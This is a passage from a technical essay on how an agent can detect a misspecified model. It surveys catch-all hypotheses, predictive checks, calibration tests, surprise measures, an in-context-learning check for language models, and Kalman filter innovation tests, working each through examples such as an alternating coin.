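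The coin agent reaches the same bound if it gives the catch-all the same prior as each bias and lets it predict fair tosses. Belief in the catch-all then starts at 0.1 and approaches 0.5 whenever the tosses stay evenly split, whether or not the coin is fair, because the tosses rule out the unfair biases. The agent would eventually defer for good if the threshold were below 0.5, but its belief in the catch-all would never reach a threshold of 0.5.

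Ruhmkorff thinks doubt about science need not last forever. If theories remained stable for a long time while scientists tried vigorously to find alternatives, this would be evidence that no plausible alternatives remained. But that evidence might not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive. He tentatively defends the view that, until it does, scientists may reasonably be more optimistic or more pessimistic. For an artificial agent, this would leave the designer to choose the level of doubt. The agent could still treat a theory's stability as evidence, but only if someone kept looking for alternatives, since the stability of a theory nobody challenges is little evidence that no better one exists.

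### Evidence about hypotheses nobody has stated

Chloé de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that a person can assign a sensible probability to a catch-all, the hypothesis that "something else" is true. Many philosophers deny this. Awareness growth means coming to consider propositions that one had not considered before. In de Canson's main example, someone who has heard of novels and poetry collections, but not of short stories, receives a wrapped book. Critics argue that this person cannot relate "something else" to the evidence because they do not know what it would be. De Canson replies that if the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has a good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has a reason to expect current ones to fail too.

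De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A person with no training in physics may have no idea how probable supersymmetry is, even though it is a named and detailed theory. On de Canson's account, an agent that already gives some probability to "something else" can become aware of short stories by splitting that proposition into "the book is a collection of short stories" and "the book is something else still." The agent then draws a finer distinction within the same space of possibilities rather than enlarging it.

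This is a good reply to the claim that catch-alls are meaningless or always impossible to assess. To be a useful trigger, though, a catch-all also needs a probability that changes with the data the agent sees. Background evidence could sometimes make this possible. Suppose a designer has records of 1,000 earlier models and has since learned that 100 of them lacked a true hypothesis. A warning sign had appeared in 40 of those 100 and in 9 of the other 900. If a new model resembles the old ones, the chance that its class lacks the truth is 10% before anyone looks for the sign and 40/49, or about 82%, once it appears. The designer can calculate this without specifying the missing hypothesis, but only with a relevant track record, and only if someone has found out which of the old models lacked a true hypothesis.

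Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, uses criminal trials to ask when this kind of doubt should change a decision. Judges and jurors usually compare a few scenarios as if no others were possible. Jellema thinks they have to presume this, because otherwise they could never conclude that a defendant is probably guilty. The mere possibility of an unknown scenario does not defeat the presumption. But if they have good reasons to believe that there is a plausible scenario no one has thought of in which the defendant is innocent, they should not treat guilt as proven.

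Legal scholars have proposed that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires a probability of guilt of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99. Ruhmkorff calculates that a single unconceived scenario as probable as the prosecution's would limit the probability of guilt to one half. Jellema's rule does not require anyone to calculate this effect. We often cannot anticipate how an unconceived scenario would affect the case if discovered, and Jellema counts this as part of the reason not to convict.

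Of these proposals, Jellema's is the closest to a usable trigger, because the decision-maker trusts the stated hypotheses by default until there is specific evidence for doubting them. Jellema compares such evidence to expert testimony about the quality of a DNA sample, which bears on how far to trust the case and not directly on who committed the crime. The default is weak because a decision-maker who never looks for a reason to doubt may never find one, like the coin agent, whose posterior does not depend on the order of the tosses.

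## Predictive checks, calibration tests and surprise

A predictive check gives an agent a systematic way to look for such a reason. Data simulated from a good model should resemble the real data, so the agent simulates some and compares:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its belief in each.
2. It uses that hypothesis to simulate a data set as large as the real one.
3. It computes a chosen test statistic, such as the number of 1s, on the simulated data.
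4. It repeats these steps many times and finds how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

This fraction is the p-value. If it is close to 0, the model rarely produces a value as high as the real one. If it is close to 1, the model nearly always produces a value at least that high, so the real one is suspiciously low. A two-sided p-value covers both cases by doubling the smaller of the two tail probabilities.

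Suppose the agent with nine possible biases runs this check after 20 alternating tosses. By then it puts most of its belief on biases of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the statistic is the number of 1s, the real value is 10 and the p-value is 0.56, so the model passes. If the statistic is the number of switches between neighbouring tosses, the real value is 19 out of 19. A coin with bias p alternates perfectly with probability 2(p(1−p))¹⁰, where the 2 allows for either starting result. This is 1.9 in a million for a bias of 0.5 and 1.3 in a million for 0.4 or 0.6. Averaging over the agent's beliefs gives a p-value of about 1.4 in a million.

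The choice of statistic therefore determines which faults the agent can detect. A coin that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 gives ten 1s and nine switches in 20 tosses, and neither number is unusual. The agent could detect the pattern by counting how often a toss differs from the one two places earlier. This happens in 18 out of 18 cases, which has a p-value of 2.7 in a million. A designer could give the agent many statistics, but each can raise false alarms. With 20 independent statistics and a threshold of 0.05 for each, a correct model would fail at least one check 64% of the time.

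### Drawing from the prior or the posterior

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024) trace the history of predictive checks in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. In 1980 Box proposed simulating from the prior. Donald Rubin replaced the prior with the posterior in 1984, as Irwin Guttman had suggested in 1967. In 1996 Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern allowed the statistic to depend on the hypothesis as well as the data. One such statistic is the average squared distance between the observations and the drawn hypothesis's predictions.

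Box's version can reveal a conflict between the data and the prior. For example, suppose an agent starts with 0.99 probability on a bias of 0.1, spreads the rest evenly over the other eight biases, and then sees ten 1s in 20 tosses. Simulations from its prior produce ten or more 1s only 0.6% of the time, so the prior check fails. But the agent has already corrected its mistake by updating on the tosses, which nearly rule out the bias of 0.1. Simulations from its posterior produce ten or more 1s 56% of the time, so the posterior check passes.

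The posterior predictive check suits an agent about to act better than the prior version, because the agent needs to know whether its current beliefs are sound. It is also more practical when the prior is very vague. An agent cannot simulate from a prior that is flat over an infinite range, but the resulting posterior may still be usable.

### A check that can never fail

A weakness of the posterior check is that it uses the data twice. The agent fits its beliefs to the data, then checks whether the same data look typical under those beliefs. For some statistics, any data would look typical.

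Suppose an agent assumes its n readings come from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean, and has a flat prior for the mean. Its posterior for the mean is centred on the sample mean, with variance σ²/n. Simulating a data set adds another σ²/n of sampling variance, so the simulated sample mean has a normal distribution centred on the real one, with variance 2σ²/n. Half of the simulated means lie above the real mean, so the p-value is always exactly 0.5.

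If σ = 1 and the readings are 0, 0, 0 and 1,000, the sample mean is 250, and the check on the mean still gives 0.5. A check on the largest reading would reject the model, because the agent expects readings within a few units of 250.

Moran and colleagues show that a normal prior leads to the same result in large samples. In their comparison, the p-value of the mean tends to 0.5 both for normal data and for data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that its mean does not exist. More generally, a posterior p-value degenerates in this way if the statistic is perfectly correlated with the fitted parameters, and behaves properly if it is independent of them.

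This explains the two results for the coin. The posterior depends only on the number of 1s, so it adapts to whatever that number is. With fifteen 1s in 20 tosses, the p-value for the number of 1s would have been 0.54. The number of switches can vary while the number of 1s stays the same, so fitting the bias does not hide an unusual number of switches.

Statisticians have tried to correct the p-value after computing it. To do this, the agent simulates many data sets from its model, runs the whole check on each, and finds where the real p-value falls among the simulated ones. This controls the rate of false alarms, but Moran and colleagues show that it cannot recover information the statistic has lost. In their example, the corrected p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

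### Testing on data held back

Moran and colleagues' own remedy is to split the data. The agent updates its beliefs on one part and compares its simulations with the other. If it is estimating a mean and assumes the readings are normal, it expects the two halves to have similar averages. With 100 readings in each half and σ = 1, the difference should have a standard deviation of 0.14, and a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the model when the difference exceeds 0.28. If the readings are actually standard Cauchy, the average of 100 varies as much as a single reading, so the test rejects the model 91% of the time. With 10,000 readings in each half, it does so 99% of the time.

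The three experiments by Moran and colleagues all favour the holdout check, though they concern different faults.

One experiment fitted a regression with 100 predictors to 50 simulated observations, varying how far the prior let the coefficients stray from 0. When the prior allowed large values, the model fitted noise and the holdout check rejected it. The posterior check and two repaired versions of it never rejected the model. But the data came from a linear model with normal noise, and the prior always gave some weight to every set of coefficients, so the hypothesis class contained the truth throughout. A rejection by the holdout check can therefore mean that an agent with little data has a bad prior, even though its hypothesis class is correctly specified.

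The second experiment used 100,000 *New York Times* articles and a model that treats each article as a mixture of topics. The check inferred an article's topics from half its words and tested the model on the other half. It began to reject the model above 200 topics, when the model was overfitting, while the posterior check still gave p-values near 0.5 at 1,000 topics. Neither check rejected models with too few topics, and Moran and colleagues had seen the same in related work. There, a model with too few components spread its predictions so widely that the real data did not look unusual, which means an agent can pass a check by making vague predictions.

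The third experiment is the closest to misspecification as defined here. Moran and colleagues took data with curved relationships and fitted a model that allows only straight-line ones. The holdout check rejected the model in 63.2% of trials, and the posterior check rejected it in 12.6%.

Holding data back would not help an agent that checks its model of the alternating coin by counting 1s. Any held-back stretch of 100 tosses has exactly fifty 1s, the most probable number under a bias of 0.5. The data fit too well, but the agent cannot tell from a single comparison whether the count always matches exactly or did so this time by chance.

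### Many small splits

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, show when a check based on a single split can fail to detect misspecification. As the data grow, the chance of detection goes to 1 if the fitted model gets the average value of the statistic wrong, but otherwise levels off at a value that depends on the statistic's spread. For example, if an agent assumes a standard deviation of 1 and checks the mean at the 5% level, the check rejects the model in 33% of cases when the true standard deviation is 2, and in fewer than 0.01% when it is 0.5, however large the sample.

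Their remedy, the divided check, cuts the data into k blocks and runs a separate split check on each. If the model is correct, the k p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which a standard test can check. They recommend setting k a little below the square root of the number of observations.

The alternating coin shows why this is useful, even though Li and Huggins's theorems assume independent observations. If an agent splits 400 tosses into 20 blocks of 20, and in each block fits the model to the first ten tosses and counts the 1s in the other ten, the count is 5 every time, so all 20 p-values are identical. The probability that a fair coin would give exactly five 1s all 20 times is less than one in a trillion. The agent can therefore detect the fault from how little the count varies between blocks, although it couldn't from the count in one large sample.

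The extra sensitivity needs plenty of data. In 1882 Simon Newcomb timed the passage of light over a fixed distance 66 times, and a few of his readings were far too low for a normal distribution. Li and Huggins obtained these two-sided p-values for a normal model:

| Statistic | Posterior check | Single split | Divided check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.996 | 0.608 | 0.533 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 | below 0.001 | 0.239 |
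| 5th percentile | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.592 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.762 | 0.259 |

The posterior check gives values near 1 for the mean and standard deviation, the two quantities that the normal model fits to the data, but it detects misfit in both percentiles. The single split detects misfit in the standard deviation but not in the upper percentile. The divided check, with about nine readings in each block, detects no misfit.

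The order reverses with larger samples. Li and Huggins modelled delays among 327,346 flights from New York City in 2013 with a distribution with too few long delays. With a statistic based on the average delay, the posterior check never rejected the model. The single split rejected it about half the time at every sample size from 500 to 5,000, and the divided check, as the sample grew, soon rejected it every time.

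The posterior check can do better than split checks. It outperformed every split version in a simulation with grouped data, where readings within each group varied more than the model assumed and the statistic was suited to detecting this excess variation. Strong priors can also cause false alarms. When the true value lay in the upper tail of the prior, the single split raised too many false alarms once the prior carried about a tenth of the information behind each posterior, and the divided check did so once it carried a hundredth.

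The result of a check also depends on which data the agent holds back. Li and Huggins fitted a better model of flight delays, which used the month, the day of the week and the distance. The single split gave a p-value of 0.626 when the held-back flights were scattered through the year, but below 0.001 when they were the latest flights. Similarly, an elaborate model of daily births in the United States from 1969 to 1988 often passed when it filled gaps in the record, but failed almost every check when it had to forecast the later years. An agent deciding what to do next is also forecasting, so it should hold back the most recent data.

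### Passing with the wrong explanation

A model can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, study models that generate data from unobserved quantities called latent variables. Data simulated from the prior for these variables often look unrealistic. Many modern systems instead fit the model first, estimate which latent values the real data imply, and draw from that collection of values, called the aggregated posterior, to generate new data.

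Dutta and Moran's check tests this two-stage procedure. It fits the model on one part of the data, builds the aggregated posterior from a second part, and compares simulations with a third. They tried it on data with ten measured variables and two latent ones. The model assumed that the latent variables followed a single normal distribution, but they formed two clusters, containing 70% and 30% of the cases. Over 500 simulated data sets, simulations from the assumed prior almost always failed, while the p-values of the aggregated check were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be for a correct model.

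That is the right result if the user only wants realistic data, since the simulations did resemble the real data. It is worrying for a self-check, because the model was wrong about the latent variables and the aggregated posterior masked the error by taking on the clusters in the data. The statistic was also only the overall average of the measurements. This check would not alert an agent whose decision depended on the assumed normal distribution.

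Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, turn the gap between explaining and predicting into a diagnostic. They compare the ordinary posterior with a second set of weights on the same hypotheses, which they choose for the quality of its predictions. Both sets minimize a loss plus the divergence from the prior, and they differ in the order of two operations:

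- ordinary Bayes: −Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + D(Q‖Q₀)
- prediction-centred: −Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + D(Q‖Q₀)

Here θ is a hypothesis, Q the weights, Q₀ the prior and yᵢ the observations. The ordinary version averages the logarithms, so each hypothesis has to account for all the data on its own. The other version takes the logarithm of the average, so different hypotheses can account for different observations.

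Suppose an agent assumes that readings are normal with a standard deviation of 1 around one unknown mean, but half the readings cluster near −3 and half near 3. Ordinary Bayes settles on a mean of 0, which gives a reading of 3 a probability density of 0.004. Splitting the weight between means of −3 and 3 gives the same reading a density of 0.20. The prediction-centred weights therefore stay spread across both means, while the ordinary posterior narrows. If one hypothesis were true, both would concentrate on it.

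Liu and colleagues report that a formal test based on this comparison detects misspecification in simulations. The test repeats the fitting on many simulated data sets, which is too slow for problems such as seismic tomography, the mapping of underground rock from the travel times of seismic waves. For that problem, they instead compared the two sets of weights by eye, and could distinguish a correct model from one with the wrong sensor locations.

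The comparison can reveal only faults that mixing the hypotheses would fix. Mixing coin biases toss by toss produces another bias, so no mixture predicts alternation. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the prediction-centred weights on the nine biases stay at the prior, because the prior already forecasts 0.5 and has zero divergence from itself. The ordinary posterior concentrates on a bias of 0.5. The two sets of weights therefore differ, but they would differ just as much for a fair coin, and their forecasts agree in both cases.

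### Calibration and the probability integral transform

An agent can also test its calibration directly, usually by grouping its forecasts into bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. From toss 9 on, the coin agent's forecasts all lie between 0.45 and 0.5. If they all go into one bin, the agent looks well calibrated because half the tosses are 1s, and the test doesn't detect the pattern.

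For forecasts of quantities such as temperature, the probability integral transform replaces the bins. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If an agent's forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the actual temperature is 22, the transform is 0.84. If the forecasts are right, the transforms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% below 0.1, 20% below 0.2 and so on. Forecasts that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1, and forecasts that are too wide produce too many near 0.5.

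A coin has only two outcomes, so the agent draws each transform at random from a range. With a forecast of 0.5, the range is 0 to 0.5 for an outcome of 0, and 0.5 to 1 for an outcome of 1. Over 200 alternating tosses, the transforms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they pass a test of their overall distribution. But if the forecasts were correct and used only earlier data, the transforms would also be independent of each other. Here low and high values alternate, and the correlation between neighbours is about −0.75, whereas under independence it would typically be within 0.07 of zero. A test for correlation between successive transforms therefore detects the fault easily.

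Some versions of the transform lose this information. An agent can compute each forecast from the whole data set, from earlier observations only, or from all observations except the one it is forecasting. Forecasting from the whole data set uses the data twice, which pulls the values towards 0.5. Using only earlier observations suits data that arrive in order. The leave-one-out version, which Tesso and Vehtari (2026) study in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, avoids the direct double use and doesn't need ordered data.

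The leave-one-out forecasts share nearly all their data, so their transforms depend on each other even when the model is correct. Tesso and Vehtari prove that the covariance between any two of them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The dependence can still matter if the model has many parameters relative to n, because tests that assume independence then reject bad models too rarely.

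They propose computing a p-value at each point and combining the results in a way that tolerates dependence. They transform each p-value p into tan((0.5 − p)π) and compare the average with a Cauchy distribution. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become roughly 318, 0.73, 0 and −0.73. Their average is about 80, which gives a combined p-value of 0.004. One extreme value dominates the average, and correlations between the terms have little effect on how often that happens, so the Cauchy approximation is good for small significance thresholds.

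Tolerating dependence is sensible when the dependence is only a by-product of the calculation, but for the alternating coin it is the evidence that the model is wrong. Leaving out one toss barely moves the forecast from 0.5, and the transforms are still spread almost evenly, so a test designed to tolerate dependence would pass this model. An agent whose observations arrive in order should also test their order.

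### Two kinds of surprise

If an agent gave an outcome probability p, its surprise at that outcome can be measured as −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. An agent facing a random process expects some surprise, so high surprise is not in itself a fault. The agent should instead compare the surprise it experiences with the surprise it expected.

Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands on 1 with probability 0.9. It expects an average surprise of 0.47 bits per toss. If the coin is fair, the average is 1.74 bits. Over 20 tosses with ten of each result, the total surprise is 34.7 bits. The agent expected 9.4 bits, so the total is about six standard deviations too high. Total surprise is a good test statistic here.

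Comparing actual surprise with expected surprise fails completely for an agent that always forecasts 0.5. Its surprise is exactly 1 bit on every toss, as it expected, so no sequence of tosses can produce a discrepancy. The agent with nine biases comes close to this. Its total surprise over 200 alternating tosses is 203 bits, or 1.016 per toss, and nearly all the excess comes from the early tosses, when it was still learning the bias. An agent that knew the pattern would have zero surprise, but without a hypothesis that predicts alternation, the coin agent cannot tell that its own surprise could be lower.

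Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, using the divergence D(new beliefs‖old beliefs). For the coin agent, it falls from 0.21 bits at the first toss to about 0.001 bits at toss 200. By then the agent has almost stopped learning from each toss, even though each is still as unexpected as a fair coin's.

Bayesian surprise tends to 0 as an agent settles on one hypothesis, however wrong that hypothesis is, because once the agent gives it all its belief, no observation the hypothesis allows can change that belief. A low value is therefore only weak evidence that the model is right, as is a falling rate of questions to a mentor.

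Bayesian surprise is more informative when it stays high. For the agent that considers only biases of 1/4 and 3/4, it stays at about 0.2 bits per toss as the coin alternates, because the agent's beliefs never settle. If one of its hypotheses were true, they would eventually settle, so endless large updates are a reason to suspect that none of them is. But an agent that deferred whenever Bayesian surprise was high would also hand over many decisions early on, when even a well-specified agent should make large updates.

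### Checking a language model on examples in its prompt

Unlike the coin agent, a large language model does not come with a list of hypotheses or a posterior over them. It can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) adapt the predictive check to test whether a given model suits a given task.

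They illustrate the problem with Llama-2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Given examples of film reviews labelled positive or negative, it classified a new negative review correctly in all the sampled responses. Given pairs of medical questions labelled similar or different, it called a similar pair "different" half the time, and its answers to the medical task were on average no better than random. A user would like to know in advance whether the model can handle a given task.

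Jesson and colleagues treat the model as if it were a Bayesian agent with hidden hypotheses about the task. They cannot draw one of those hypotheses directly, so they let the model invent more data:

1. Start with the n real examples and have the model generate further ones, adding each to the prompt before it generates the next, until there are N in total.
2. With this longer prompt fixed, have the model generate a fresh set of n examples.
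3. Using the same prompt, compute the model's total surprise at the generated set and at a set of real examples held back from the start.
4. Repeat the procedure many times. The p-value is the fraction of runs in which the generated set was at least as surprising as the real one.

The invented examples stand in for the hidden hypothesis. A long enough run of data from one hypothesis would identify it, so generating each run amounts to choosing a hypothesis that fits the real examples. Jesson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with infinitely many invented examples, the result equals the p-value of a predictive check that draws hypotheses from the posterior.

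Real prompts are finite, which introduces an error whose size the paper leaves to future work. The paper also assumes that the order of the examples does not affect the model's probabilities, or at least that those probabilities approximate a distribution in which order has no effect. If order does affect a language model's answers, the invented examples may drift in a way that no fixed hypothesis would explain.

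The problem of the 50% forecast recurs when surprise is the statistic. Suppose a model gives "similar" and "different" equal probability for every pair of medical questions, and the check scores only the labels. The real labels and the labels the model generates all have a surprise of 1 bit, so the model passes the check even though its answers are useless. A model that was confident and often wrong would fail, because the real labels would be far more surprising on average than the labels it generates. The check can therefore catch unjustified confidence, but it needs a separate measure of accuracy to catch a model that has learned nothing about the task and gives suitably uncertain answers.

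## Innovation tests in Kalman filters

For decades, engineers have run predictive checks on the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a quantity, such as a ship's position or the temperature of the atmosphere, from noisy measurements. The filter is a Bayesian agent whose beliefs are always normal distributions, so it stores only a best estimate and a variance for its uncertainty. Its forecast of the next measurement is also a normal distribution, so the check needs no simulation. The check also doesn't require the quantity's true value, so the filter can run it at every step.

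In the simplest version, the target has a position x on a line. At each step, x changes by a random amount with mean 0 and variance q, the process noise. A sensor then gives a reading z, which is x plus a random error with mean 0 and variance r, the measurement noise. Let m be the filter's current estimate of x and P its variance. The filter processes each new reading as follows:

1. Prediction: the estimate stays at m, and its variance grows to P⁻ = P + q.
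2. Innovation: e = z − m, the measurement minus the prediction. If the model is right, e has mean 0 and variance S = P⁻ + r.
3. Gain: K = P⁻/S, the fraction of the innovation that the filter accepts as a correction.
4. Update: the new estimate is m + Ke, and its variance is (1 − K)P⁻.

For example, if m = 10, P⁻ = 1, r = 1 and the sensor reads 12, then e = 2, S = 2 and K = 0.5. The new estimate is 11, with a variance of 0.5. If the sensor had read 1,000, the variance would still be 0.5. As Gustafsson and Hendeby point out in *Kalman Filter Properties*, measurements affect the estimate but not its variance, so an engineer can compute the variance before any data arrive. The filter therefore reports the same uncertainty whether its predictions are accurate or not.

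### Divergence

A filter diverges when its actual error grows far beyond the error it reports. Suppose a filter assumes a stationary target (q = 0) and unit measurement noise (r = 1), and takes the first reading as its first estimate. After n readings, its estimate is their average, and its variance and gain are both 1/n. But the target actually moves 0.1 per step. The average of its past positions lies halfway along its path, so the estimate trails the target by 0.05(n − 1) on average. The last column below gives the expected value of e²/S, which would be 1 for a correct filter.

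| Step | Gain | Reported standard deviation | Average error | Expected e²/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 9.85 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 4.95 | 25.75 |

By step 60, the average error is 23 times the reported standard deviation. The reading at that step is on average 3 units ahead of the estimate, but with a gain of 1/60 the filter corrects by only 0.05, while the target moves twice as far. This happens at every step, so the filter never catches up.

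### The normalised innovation squared test

The ratio e²/S is the normalised innovation squared, or NIS. For a correct filter, it has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, and lies between 0.001 and 5.02 in 95% of cases. With d readings per step, e becomes a vector and S a matrix, and the statistic eᵀS⁻¹e has d degrees of freedom and a mean of d.

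Values above or below the range count against the filter. *Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter as overconfident if its NIS is too high, because its errors are larger than it predicts, and underconfident if its NIS is too low. The paper also describes a more direct test that applies the same idea to the error in the estimate itself. This test needs the true state, so engineers usually run it in simulations.

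A single reading contains little information, so engineers often add up the NIS over a window of recent steps. The innovations of a correct filter are independent, so the sum over five steps has five degrees of freedom and lies between 0.83 and 12.83 in 95% of cases. For the moving target, the single-step test has a 12% chance of raising an alarm at step 20 and a 77% chance at step 60. A five-step window increases these chances to 20% and over 99%. By step 20, though, the average error is already more than four times the reported standard deviation, so the alarm may well come late.

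Piché (2014), in *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, proved that the NIS test is a prior predictive check of the kind Box proposed. Before a reading arrives, the filter's forecast for it is a normal distribution with mean m and variance S, so the chi-square distribution gives exactly the p-value that simulated readings would approximate. The "prior" is based on earlier readings only, so the test avoids fitting and checking the model with the same data, a problem that weakens posterior checks.

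Piché found two more ways to derive the NIS test. The first compares the new reading with the updated estimate instead of the predicted one and rescales the difference. The second multiplies the filter's variances by an unknown factor and tests whether the data put that factor far from 1. This gives the NIS test when the prior for the factor is suitably vague.

Piché evaluated the test by simulating a target with a position and a velocity for 100 steps. The filter assumed that both noise terms were 1, while their true values varied. The table gives the percentage of steps at which the NIS fell outside its 95% range.

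| True noise | One reading | Window of five steps | Five sensors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Process noise 10 times larger | 27 | 63 | 28 |
| Measurement noise 10 times larger | 29 | 66 | 95 |
| Process noise 10 times smaller | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Measurement noise 10 times smaller | 3 | 14 | 56 |

The paper prints the bounds for ten degrees of freedom beside the window results, but the percentages fit the correct bounds for five. Extra sensors help greatly with measurement noise because the filter can compare them with each other, but they hardly help with process noise, which moves the target and so affects all five readings together. The test almost never detected that the process noise was smaller than assumed. A filter with this fault overestimates its variance, so if it deferred whenever its variance was high, it would defer more often than necessary.

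Piché also tried a posterior predictive version, which compares each reading with a forecast that has already used that reading. With one sensor, this statistic equals the NIS multiplied by r/(2P⁻ + r). When P⁻ equals r, the statistic is a third of the NIS, so even a correct filter produces values that look too small. In the five-step window, the posterior version caught at least 91% of the cases with less noise than assumed, but it also raised an alarm 59% of the time when the filter was correct.

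### The whiteness test

Squaring an innovation discards its sign, which can be the clearest evidence of a fault. If a filter's innovations alternate between +1 and −1 expected standard deviations, its NIS is exactly 1 at every step, so the filter always passes the NIS test even though each innovation can be predicted from the last. A correct filter's innovations are white, meaning they have mean 0 and are uncorrelated over time.

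Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, proposed a correlation test of whether a filter is working optimally. A simple version divides the average product of neighbouring innovations by their average square. Over 20 steps, a correct filter gives a value within about 0.44 of zero in 95% of cases. For the moving target, the expected product over steps 41 to 60 is 0.86 times the expected square. The test should measure innovations from zero, not from their sample mean, because they are consistently positive but otherwise close to independent, and subtracting the mean would remove nearly all of this correlation.

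Keeping the innovations' signs also improves detection at earlier steps. Over steps 16 to 20, a test of whether the normalised innovations average 0 detects the moving target half the time, compared with 20% for the summed NIS.

Weather forecasters use similar tests on much larger systems, where a model of the atmosphere makes the predictions. In *Bias and data assimilation*, Dee examined innovations for temperatures from weather balloons across the Northern Hemisphere in January and February 2005. The innovations had too much power at periods longer than ten days and a strong peak at one day, whereas white innovations would have had equal power at all frequencies. Dee thought the daily peak near the ground might come from the model underestimating the temperature difference between day and night. Higher up, the more likely cause was sunlight warming the balloons' instruments.

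### A sensor bias that leaves no trace

In the last example, model errors and instrument errors produced the same kind of pattern. They can also cancel. Dee shows that, to a first approximation, the average innovation equals the average measurement error minus the average prediction error. If the measurements and predictions are both 5 units too high on average, the average innovation is 0.

A Kalman filter can produce this cancellation by learning. Suppose the target is stationary, as the filter assumes, but the sensor always reads 5 units too high. The filter takes its first estimate from the sensor, so both are off by the same amount from the start. After 60 steps, the average error is 5 and the reported standard deviation is 0.13. This filter is further from the truth than the one with the moving target, yet its innovations have exactly the distribution they should, with an expected NIS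 of 1. No test on the innovations can detect the fault, because a target at 95 with this sensor produces the same readings as a target at 100 with an accurate one.

A trustworthy starting estimate would help reveal the sensor's bias, but only for a while. If the filter starts with an independent estimate whose variance is 0.25, the first reading has an expected normalized innovation squared (NIS) of 21. As the filter incorporates more biased readings, the expected NIS falls to 1.7 at step 20 and 1.1 at step 60. A test that began at step 60 would have little chance of detecting the bias.

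Krigman, Smith and Tipton (2007), in *Monitoring of sensor covariance consistency*, found similar problems when they tested innovations from biased sensors in simulated tracking data. They found innovations reliable for detecting that a filter's reported variances are all wrong by the same factor, but for bias they recommend testing the state estimates instead. That test requires a reference, such as a second sensor whose bias is known.

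Engineers usually deal with a suspected constant bias by having the filter estimate it too, as Zanetti and Bishop explain in *Kalman Filters with Uncompensated Biases* (2012). This cannot work in the example above, because the readings depend only on the sum of position and bias. *On the identification of stochastic biases in linear time invariant systems* (1995) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for biases to remain partly hidden in this way. The condition depends on the equations for the system and its sensors, so an engineer can check for this problem before the filter receives any data.

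### Filters that discard the evidence

Many filters also reject readings that look like outliers. The usual rule, which Gustafsson and Hendeby describe, skips the update if the NIS exceeds a threshold called the gate. This protects the estimate from faulty readings, but it biases a self-check that uses only the accepted readings, since those are the ones that agreed with the model.

Barak Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, calculated the size of this effect for a correct filter. If Z is the NIS with d readings per step, and the gate accepts values up to τ, the covariance of the accepted innovations shrinks from S to γS, where

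γ = E[Z | Z ≤ τ] / d.

For two readings per step and a gate that accepts a fraction p of them, the average accepted NIS is

2 × (1 + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) / p).

This gives an average of 1.49 for p = 0.90, 1.69 for p = 0.95 and 1.91 for p = 0.99, compared with 2 without a gate. The average falls further if several candidate readings pass the gate and the filter uses the one closest to its prediction. At p = 0.95, it falls to 0.91 with two independent candidates and to 0.19 with ten.

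These figures are for a correct filter, but the same distribution also shows how a gate affects the average NIS of a faulty one. If the true variance of the innovations is 1.4 times what the filter reports, the NIS would average 2.8 without a gate. With a gate designed to accept 95% of readings, the accepted ones average 2.00, which is the textbook value for a correct filter. If the true variance is four times the reported one, the gate reduces the average from 8 to 2.6.

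Dividing by γ corrects for the gate. The filter with 1.4 times the variance would then have an average of 2.4, which is visibly too high. Counting the rejected readings is an even simpler precaution. The filter with 1.4 times the variance accepts 88% of its readings instead of 95%, and the filter with four times the variance accepts only 53%. With the moving target, the filter would eventually reject almost everything and its estimate would stop moving, but the NIS of the readings it accepted could never exceed the gate.

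An uncorrected gate can also make a good filter worse if an automatic procedure adjusts the noise terms to make the average NIS match its expected value. In Or's simulation of a target moving in two dimensions, a procedure that adjusted the noise to raise the average accepted NIS toward 2 set the measurement noise to 0.80 times its true value. A lower noise setting narrows the gate, so the filter rejects more good readings. With the corrected statistic, the procedure set the measurement noise to 1.04 times its true value, and the filter tracked the target more accurately.

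### After a failed test

Gustafsson and Hendeby say that someone has to redesign the filter if its model of the target or the sensors is wrong, but that a restart is enough after outliers, missing data or numerical trouble. In the moving-target example, restarting the filter at step 60 would remove the lag at first, but 60 steps later the average error would be back to 2.95.

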